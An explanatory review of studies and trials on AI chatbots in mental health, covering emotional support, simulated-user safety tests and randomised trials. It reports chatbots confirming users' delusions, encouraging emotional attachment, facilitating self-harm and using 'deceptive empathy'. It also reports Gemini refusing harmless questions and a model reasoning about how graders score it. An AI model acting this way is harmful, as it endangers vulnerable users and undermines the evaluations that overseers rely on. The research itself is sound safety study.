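The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies, with 1,233 participants in total, which its researchers ran with Durham University and published in the journal *Emotion*. Human volunteers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote messages of support for everyday upsets, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Nobody told the recipients whether a human or a model had written the message. When the situation involved anger or fear, recipients found the models' messages more supportive and felt better after reading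 them. When it involved sadness, the two kinds of message worked equally well.

Specific suggestions, such as a breathing exercise, improved messages from both people and models. Adding or removing a phrase such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful a message was, so sympathy alone did not explain the models' advantage.

Participants judged how supportive the messages were and how they felt afterwards. These ratings are a reasonable measure for a quarrel about housework, where little can go wrong, but a poor one for someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts or believes that the neighbours can hear their thoughts. A kind reply can miss the danger or confirm the belief. The human writers were also not therapists, and friends can do more than send messages. Sarah Walker of Durham, one of the researchers, noted that they can go on a walk with someone as well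 as suggest it.

### Tests of clinical judgement in 2025

Three studies from 2025 tested whether chatbots respond as a careful professional would. The models they used are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later tests examine many of the same problems.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, by Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and other universities, tested models including GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models. The researchers gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. The researchers also tested the models' replies to statements a therapist might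 hear. When a user claimed to be dead, for example, models often responded to the feeling without saying that the person was alive. According to DHInsights, the Stanford team concluded that no AI system could yet meet the ethical and emotional demands of therapy, even with ideal instructions. A chatbot that fails this demanding standard might still be useful to someone who only wants to talk through a bad day.

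Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of answering each question directly, and the researchers then asked each chatbot every question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered the safest questions, such as requests for statistics, and did not directly answer the most dangerous ones, but they were inconsistent on the questions in between. Gemini often declined to answer even harmless questions. A chatbot that handles obvious cases well can therefore still be unpredictable with a person whose intentions are unclear.

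Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University studied whole counselling sessions in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Seven trained peer counsellors held sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to use cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed simulated sessions for breaches of professional ethics. The researchers identified 15 kinds of breach, including poor handling of crises and "deceptive empathy", in which a model uses phrases such as "I understand" to suggest a human bond. The raters in the Manchester studies could have counted the same phrases as support.

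### How tests with simulated users work

Many dangers appear only after several messages, but researchers cannot ethically look for them by sending suicidal people to an untested chatbot. Most studies therefore use a second language model to play the distressed person. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that the American mental health company Spring Health developed with clinicians. The test covers only suicide risk.

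The test uses 100 invented personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each has an age, a gender, a level of financial stress and clinical details, such as past suicidal thoughts, isolation and willingness to disclose. A language model plays each persona in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. In early versions, these simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then instructed the model to write more like each persona and to leave once the persona would no longer expect useful answers. Many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

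Another model then grades the conversation in five areas: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the person towards human care, was supportive, and was honest about the limits of AI. The grader answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds in an area determines whether the rating there is "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", so readers can see exactly which mistake led to the rating. An area is rated "best practice" only if the grader finds no fault in it. According to the newsletter writer epachesky in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, between 10% and 30% of ratings in an early version of the test were in the most harmful category.

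### What delusions change

*Lost in Delusion* used simulated users to isolate the effect of a delusion on chatbots' answers. It based 30 personas on 40 reported cases. Their delusions concerned a bond with an AI, a conscious or godlike AI, or a spiritual mission. A language model played two versions of each persona, one with the delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. Over 16 turns, the persona moved from casual chat to thoughts of suicide, self-harm or hurting someone else.

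When the delusion was present, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of their replies. The other four were open models, which anyone can download and run. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed the delusion in 41% of replies, and the three smaller models did so in 53–61%.

The weaker models detected the user's distress but often failed to act on it. When the researchers asked the models to assess the user first, every model reported moderate distress in at least 88% of the most dangerous turns, with or without a delusion. Yet OLMo 3, one of the small models, pointed the user towards help in only 8.3% of its replies at this stage when the user was delusional, compared with 37.2% otherwise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was delusional.

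A reply's empathy was a poor guide to its safety in these conversations. Among the open models' replies that validated a delusional user's emotions, 73–81% also confirmed the delusion or made harm more likely. The rate was 28–38% when the user was distressed but not delusional.

The researchers also tried to fix the open models with extra instructions. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its agreement with delusions. Telling it to check for a delusion and then plan its reply did reduce it, but the check was unreliable. OLMo 3 missed 80% of delusional messages, while the smallest Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not delusional. A company that relied on such a check could leave some people unprotected and treat others as delusional because they were upset.

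### What gets worse in long conversations

Moore and colleagues also used the real chats in *DelusionEval* to test the effect of conversation length. At each point, the model receives only the original messages, so its own replies never affect what the user writes next.

When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. With 350 earlier messages added to the conversation, the rate rose to 41.1%. The second figure comes only from conversations long enough to supply that many messages, so the two figures do not cover exactly the same cases. After the researchers allowed for the possibility that the model was copying bad replies already in the conversation, every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about four.

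Some models are less prone to this kind of drift than others. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become attached to them.

The simulated users began with ordinary concerns: homework, a short story, a difficult friendship and, for a recently widowed man, small talk. They then treated the chatbot more and more as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people. Each conversation ran for up to 12 turns, and graders scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

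When a user applied all three kinds of pressure at once, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5 on average by the twelfth turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 0.5, and GPT-5's scores hardly changed from turn to turn. One Gemini reply assured the widower that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective". The simulated users had instructions to keep escalating even when a chatbot resisted, so these results show how models respond to mounting pressure, not to conversation length alone. In *Lost in Delusion*, by contrast, how quickly distress built up made no detectable difference to average safety.

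A chatbot's early replies may matter most to the safety of a conversation. According to the University of Oxford, researchers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with various psychological vulnerabilities. The test, called SIM-VAIL, was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Risk often grew gradually as apparently supportive replies reinforced the user's problem. When the researchers replaced a single worrying reply near the start, the rest of the conversation became safer. If the same is true of real users, correcting a chatbot's first mistake could prevent many later ones.

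### How newer models compare with older ones

*DelusionEval* compares models' replies to the same real conversations. The table gives the share of each model's replies that showed a given behaviour. Each column is based on a different set of conversations.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
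| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 1.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.5% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 3.0% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

OpenAI's models became more likely to endorse delusions, then much less likely. Google's newer model also improved, but still endorsed delusions in almost a third of replies. Among the Claude models, the small Haiku 4.5 discouraged self-harm more often than the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The self-harm figures come from only five or six people's conversations, so small differences mean little. Moore and colleagues also advise against using the results to compare companies' progress over time, because the companies released their models at different times.

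Other tests mostly show improvement too. The SIM-VAIL researchers found significantly less worrying behaviour in newer models. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, adds that such behaviour was most common with simulated psychosis and mania and least common with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In CoMPASS, however, Gemini 3 Flash encouraged attachment about as much as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with average scores of 0.82 and 0.80.

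The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymous patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

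Transluce also found that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support and then write the note anyway. This is better than writing it without expressing concern, but a test that only checked for a hotline number would count the reply as safe.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models tested by the company mpathic generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10–15 turns long. It also tested the models on conversations about eating disorders, including some with people who present their behaviour as fitness or self-discipline. In the suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, according to GeekWire, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but sometimes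 did too little to help.

### What companies report about their own models

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which accompanied an October 2025 update to GPT-5, contains OpenAI's largest published set of measurements. Automated graders scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the new version with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how much less often its models broke its rules in real use.

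| Subject | Automated score, August to October | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Estimated fall in rule-breaking replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

The clinicians' results are the most persuasive because people outside the automated system judged the replies. They show a smaller improvement than the jump from 27% to 92%, but the columns can't be compared directly because they use different conversations and different earlier models. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was likely. It also uses the same detailed guides to train and test its models, so a high score shows that the model learned OpenAI's rules,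 whether or not those rules are the best ones.

OpenAI has since changed how it tests. The system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, includes conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. In August 2026 OpenAI added tests of how the model treats under-18s. It ran the mental health tests for GPT-5.6 at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use. This is sensible, since a good score achieved with long reasoning would be weak evidence of the quality of the quick replies most people receive.

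OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, answered difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests came from real use and from human testers trying to provoke failures. The improvement extends to serious cases in which the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. The overview gives no separate figure for people in distress, so it does not show how much safer the answers to them are.

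Anthropic's December 2025 figures also rely on the company's own standard. Its 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 in long conversations cannot be compared with OpenAI's 91% for suicide to judge which company's model is safer, because the two tests used different conversations and criteria.

Companies that sell therapy chatbots have a similar conflict of interest. Spring Health, which created VERA-MH, reports that its own AI first scored 76 on the test, better than general-purpose models, and reached 82 after the company used the results to improve it. The improvement may be real, but Belli and colleagues themselves warn that an evaluation stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

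### Whether the scores measure safety

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement, and changing the model can change the result. Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 independently grade all 800 of their conversations. The two models ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, but Claude gave 52.4% of replies the best possible score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave it to only 8.9%. The chatbot that encouraged attachment most was 7.1 times as bad as the one that did so least by Claude's scores, but 2.4 times as bad by GPT-5.2's. The two sets of scores led to different conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons between users who applied one kind of pressure and users who applied none.

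Claude Sonnet 4 graded the chatbots and also played the simulated users. Two of the chatbots were other Claude models, which it might have favoured, but they also ranked best when GPT-5.2 did the grading. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between chatbots.

Human graders disagree too. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That is far from a consensus, since two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if half of all replies were desirable. In VERA-MH, trained clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the automated grader agreed with them about as well. VERA-MH's narrow questions probably make it easier to agree. But agreement shows only that people apply the criteria consistently. Belli and colleagues acknowledge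 that experts have not settled what a chatbot should do and that the guidance may change dramatically.

Simulated users are another source of error. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read VERA-MH conversations and judged how much risk each simulated user showed and how openly they disclosed it. The level of risk usually matched the researchers' instructions, but the openness matched exactly in only a minority of cases. Most mismatches were small, but they still matter because hints of suicide are harder to recognise than outright statements, so a simulated user who is too frank makes the test easier.

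The tests also leave out parts of the products that people use. VERA-MH treats every conversation as new and excludes pop-up warnings and handovers to a human, so it could miss the dangers of a chatbot's memory and the protection other safeguards provide. *DelusionEval* also leaves out memory. GPT-4o's rate of delusional behaviour in the test was 50.3%, well below the 86.2% in the original transcripts. Part of that drop is unsurprising because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, but they think missing features such as memory may also have made the model look safer than it was in use.

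A model may behave better if it recognises a test. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tracks cases in which the model reasons about how a grader will score it, and cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI was discussing tests of general behaviour, but the same problem could affect tests about distress. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any chatbot suspected the users were artificial, though a model could suspect this without mentioning it. In *DelusionEval*, the researchers replaced real names with invented ones that sometimes included professional titles, which might have looked odd in a casual chat.

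Nobody has shown that a better score on any of these tests leads to better outcomes for people at high risk. The SIM-VAIL researchers deliberately stress-tested chatbots, and they warn against reading their results as the rate of harm in ordinary use. VERA-MH gives chatbots higher scores for guiding people to human care, but in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who received more professional referrals were no more likely to have contacted a professional. *Lost in Delusion* says that only a study of real people under clinical oversight could establish whether the replies it measured would worsen psychosis. Such a study would have to follow people who use chatbots with different scores and record who gets help, who becomes more unwell and who comes to harm.

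## Randomised trials: do people feel better or worse afterwards?

In randomised trials, researchers assign people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else, then compare the groups' health weeks later. Therapy chatbots have done fairly well in these trials, mainly against depression. General-purpose chatbots have been tested in fewer trials, with weaker results.

### How the comparison group changes a result

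Suppose depressed people use a chatbot for a month and improve by 6 points on a questionnaire. Some would have improved anyway, because depression often eases with time and people tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad. Researchers therefore need a control group, and how they interpret the 6 points depends on what that group does. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the control group does | Its improvement | What the chatbot's 6 points would mean |
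|---|---|---|
| Waits for access to the chatbot | 3 points | Getting the chatbot was worth 3 points more than waiting, for whatever reason |
| Writes a daily journal | 5 points | Most of the benefit may come from time passing and a few minutes of daily reflection |
| Texts another person daily | 8 points | The chatbot may help, but human company helps more |
| Uses a different chatbot | 6 points | The two are equally helpful or equally useless |

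A waiting list is usually the easiest control to beat. Chatbot users get attention, a routine and a reason to expect improvement, which might help them whatever the chatbot wrote. People on a waiting list get none of this, and some may be disappointed. Druart, Faria and colleagues warn in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (2026) that a control that does little to engage people can inflate a chatbot's apparent benefit. If the control activity itself helps people, the trial can miss a real benefit from the chatbot.

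*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared two closely matched versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot over two weeks. One version included generative AI, which composes new replies, and the other followed fixed rules. The 160 participants did not know which version they had. This design can isolate the effect of adding generative AI, but it can't show whether either version is better than using no chatbot.

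### Therabot

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth College ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, published as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults through online advertisements, all with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them a chatbot called Therabot, which prompted them daily for four weeks and stayed available for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

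*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points among depressed people given Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waiting list. The difference between the groups was large, at about 0.85 to 0.90 SD across the two follow-ups. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also improved more with Therabot.

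Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the trial's best-known figure, a 51% average reduction in symptoms of depression. That figure is how much Therabot's users improved from the start of the trial, without subtracting the improvement that happened without the chatbot. At four weeks, people on the waiting list had improved more than two-fifths as much as those with Therabot.

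Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of good outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot to an equal amount of time with a therapist.

Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. Jacobson had not expected participants to treat it almost like a friend, and thought they felt comfortable partly because it wouldn't judge them.

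Staff also monitored these conversations. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team ready to intervene. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own, because "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

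Heinz and Jacobson have since founded a company to bring Therabot into use, and several more trials are finished or in preparation, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Heinz and Jacobson still argue for oversight by clinicians. Because they now have a financial interest in Therabot, a trial by an independent team would be especially valuable.

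### A single session after a breakup

An early benefit can shrink because the control group catches up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot that holds one conversation of about 20 minutes with someone after a breakup. They designed it to resist sycophancy. It sends one request to a Claude model for the reply and a second to check whether the conversation has identified and challenged a painful belief, such as "I'll never find love again".

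The researchers assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to a survey alone. After a week, distress had fallen by 0.70 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the survey group. After about a month, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations. It narrowed because the survey group kept improving, from 3.7 points below its starting level to 7.3 points below. The chatbot group's distress was then 9.8 points below its starting level, slightly better than at one week.

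The conversation may therefore have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which would still help someone who can't sleep. But a third of participants did not complete the one-week survey, and the chatbot group had also seen a "breakup recovery score" that might have influenced how they later rated themselves.

### Mindsurf

The strongest evidence that a therapy chatbot can help people for months comes from Mexico. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested Mindsurf, a commercial app based on cognitive behavioural therapy. They recruited participants in April and May 2025 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that mentioned emotional well-being but not an app. Participants were women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild psychological distress, no postgraduate education and a household income below about 1,435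 US dollars a month.

Of the 1,964 women who joined, 983 got free access to the app at once and 981 had to wait six months. The researchers surveyed both groups after one, two and six months. At six months, 82% of the waiting group answered, as did almost the same share of the women with the app.

#### What the app contains

The chatbot is one of four main features, alongside a mood diary, a library of audio and guided exercises, and self-assessment questionnaires. The chatbot holds open conversations and directs users to suitable exercises. The company says it bases the replies on vetted clinical material, such as treatment manuals.

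The app also has several safeguards:

- The chatbot keeps to subjects related to mental health and redirects other requests.
- If it detects a risk of self-harm, it acknowledges the distress and, depending on the severity, suggests an emergency number, a helpline or the contact person the user named when she registered.
- A separate AI system looks for signs of acute distress and flags conversations for people to review and, where appropriate, follow up.
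- Mental health professionals read a sample of anonymised conversations to find dangers that the software missed.
- The company regularly tests the chatbot with risky or unusual messages.

The trial compared this whole package with nothing, so it can't show how much the conversations contributed. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about her depression gets conversation without most of the package's other parts.

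#### What changed

Over the six months, women with the app scored 0.29 SD better than women without it on a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. The effect was 0.31 SD after one month and 0.25 SD after six, but the researchers could not rule out that it had stayed constant. On average, 50% of the women with the app had at least moderate depression during the follow-up, compared with 62% of the others. The women with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night, felt less isolated and missed slightly less work.

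These are mostly women's own reports, and people who receive a free app may want to sound grateful. Angelucci and colleagues tested for this by telling some participants, chosen at random, what the study expected to find. Telling them did not increase the measured benefit. The researchers had also asked 126 people, including economists and mental health experts, to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted an improvement of about 0.13 SD for the first two months, less than half the actual figure.

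#### Less use, lasting benefit

Most women soon stopped using Mindsurf. The share of the group using it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth and about 10% in the last. Total use averaged 242 minutes over six months.

The researchers tested whether longer use helped more. After three months, they randomly assigned half of the women with the app to keep full access and the rest to keep only the mood diary. Those with full access used the app for 68 minutes more on average, but their mental health at six months was no better than the others'. The women who improved most were not the heaviest users.

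Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early on and kept them. Even months later, women with the app more often reported doing breathing exercises, following sleep routines and setting boundaries with other people. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the habits at random, so they can't prove that the habits caused the improvement. It also points to a commercial problem, because a company that sells subscriptions earns more from a user who keeps coming back than from one who learns what she needs in a month and leaves.

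#### More psychotherapy

In this trial, women with the app were more likely to see a therapist than the control group, contrary to the worry that people will use therapy chatbots in place of one. About 20% of the women with the app had seen a therapist in the month before a survey, compared with about 15% of the control group, a relative increase of 35%. The gap widened from 3 percentage points after one month to 8 after six.

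Only four women contacted a therapist through the app, so its referral feature can't explain the rise. The rise occurred mainly among women who had started with moderate or severe distress. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made their symptoms more manageable, so they were better able to look for a therapist or benefit from the sessions. Therapy itself explained at most 5% of the improvement in mental health at two months.

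This is better evidence about seeking help than any survey of chatbot users, because the trial assigned the app at random. It applies to women who had volunteered for a study of emotional well-being, nearly a third of whom had seen a therapist in the year before the study.

#### Whether anyone got worse

The researchers did not see the conversations, so they looked for harm in the women's symptoms. With the app, severe depression was 2.7 percentage points (27%) less common and severe anxiety was 2.3 points (14%) less common. Women who began with severe distress also improved on average.

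These results make widespread harm very unlikely, but they are net figures. A drop of 2.7 percentage points among 983 women is about 27 fewer cases of severe depression. The app could have prevented 27 cases and caused none, or prevented 37 and caused 10. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that omits the longer PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so the trial can't show whether such thoughts became more or less common.

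### General-purpose chatbots

#### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The largest trial of a general-purpose chatbot had no control group that went without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice).

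Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The trial had no group that did not use ChatGPT, so nobody can tell from it whether ChatGPT made people feel better or worse.

In the trial, among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time each day, those who discussed personal subjects, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up a little lonelier but less emotionally dependent on it than those who chose their own subjects. Among heavier users, people who had impersonal conversations were more dependent than those who chose their own subjects. So intimate subjects may not be what makes people attached. People who used either of the two voice modes were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but these advantages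 faded with longer use.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, more prone to compulsive use and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but it doesn't show that longer use caused these changes, because participants decided how long to talk and only the kind of conversation was randomly assigned. A partner moving out in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

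"Heavy" use was also fairly light. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Conclusions about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night need other evidence.

#### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

A trial at the University of British Columbia had better controls. It followed 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. The researchers assigned each student one daily activity for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The AI friend ran on GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model instructed to listen and show empathy, so it was closer to a companion chatbot than ChatGPT normally is.

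Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% among those who used a chatbot or a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. It also eased students' negative moods more than the journal did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal. In the British experiment on personal advice, talking to GPT-4o about a problem had no lasting effect on well-being compared with talking to it about a hobby.

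If the researchers had only measured mood before and after each chat, the AI friend would have looked like a success. But compared with the journal group, it did no more for loneliness than writing a sentence a day. Loneliness fell within two weeks in the human group, so a lack of time alone doesn't explain the chatbot's failure.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students did express much less empathy to the chatbot than to each other. A simpler explanation is that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Another is that a fellow student can suggest meeting up, and a third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

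The students were not severely lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. A housebound widower may have no peer to text, so the journal might be the more realistic comparison for him.

The women who used Mindsurf, by contrast, did become less isolated. This doesn't show that therapy chatbots are better at relieving loneliness, because the trials differed in many ways, including the app's exercises, the much longer follow-up, and Mindsurf's control group, which got nothing, not even a journal.

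### Therapy chatbots against ChatGPT

Two trials have directly compared how well ChatGPT and a purpose-built therapy chatbot relieve depression, with different results. If ChatGPT worked as well, the therapy chatbot's clinical content would matter less than it seems to.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 185 English-speaking adults and analysed results from 147. For three weeks, one group had structured sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot that helps people find small steps towards a solution. Another group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third did neither. Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than in the third group. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

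Despite the near-tie, either chatbot could be considerably better than the other, because the margin of error on the difference ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. More than a third of participants also didn't complete the final survey. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind was harder to set up and its sessions were more rigid.

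In the second, larger trial, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to one of four groups for 28 days. One group used Nancy, a chatbot built on a model specialised in counselling. The others used ChatGPT, were given an e-book about mental health, or were put on a waiting list. Depression improved by 0.44 SD more with Nancy than with ChatGPT, 0.61 SD more than on the waiting list, and 1.10 SD more than with the e-book.

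Someone reporting this trial could therefore describe the same chatbot's effect as modest or very large, depending on which control they mentioned. Subtracting one difference from the other also implies that people given the e-book did almost 3 points worse than people who were waiting. An effect that large is hard to believe, even if reading about depression might discourage someone, and it is a reason for caution about the other differences too.

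By the same subtraction, ChatGPT improved depression by only about 0.8 points more than waiting did, a third of the benefit that Kuta and colleagues found. The two trials are still compatible on the main question, because Nancy's 2.1-point advantage over ChatGPT falls within the margin of error for ChatMind's. Together, they suggest that some, but not necessarily all, specialised chatbots are better than ChatGPT.

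People rated Nancy and ChatGPT as almost equally empathetic, although their symptoms improved by different amounts depending on which chatbot they used. In the British Columbia study, the partner who expressed less empathy reduced loneliness more. A user who chooses a chatbot by how understanding it seems could easily pick the less effective one.

The table shows how much more depression scores fell in each chatbot group than in its control group. All the trials used the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, except Mindsurf's, which used the 24-point PHQ-8.

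| Chatbot | Control group | When measured | Extra fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
| Mindsurf | Access after six months | 1, 2 and 6 months, combined | 1.6 |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Nancy | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.0 |
| Nancy | ChatGPT | 4 weeks | 2.1 |
| Nancy | E-book | 4 weeks | 5.8 |

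Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as roughly the smallest change that matters to a patient. Most of these averages are smaller, but some people improve by much more than the average. Mindsurf has the smallest figure in the table, yet it noticeably reduced the share of women with at least moderate depression. Its trial was also by far the largest and longest, and effects found in small early trials often shrink when researchers repeat them on a larger scale.

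### Who the trials leave out

Many trials exclude the people whom a chatbot's mistakes could harm most. The Therabot trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Kuta and colleagues excluded everyone in psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which describes a therapist-supervised chatbot pilot, mentions that even a similar pilot in a hospital excluded high-risk patients, such as those with active psychosis.

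Researchers have a good ethical reason to exclude people in danger, since testing an unproven chatbot on them could delay proper care. But this means a chatbot can appear safe in a trial partly because of who was admitted. For example, a chatbot that encourages delusions would do little damage in a group where nobody has them.

Screening doesn't remove every risk. Therabot's staff had to intervene over safety 15 times, although the trial had excluded people in treatment for active suicidality. In groups of mostly healthy people, such incidents can be too rare to study. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, researchers testing a chatbot's crisis procedures therefore limited the second phase to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that enough of them would disclose suicidal thoughts.

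Mindsurf's trial is a partial exception, because it admitted women with severe distress and its published entry rules do not exclude women with suicidal thoughts. But the app came with human reviewers, and the researchers measured neither suicidal thoughts nor psychosis.

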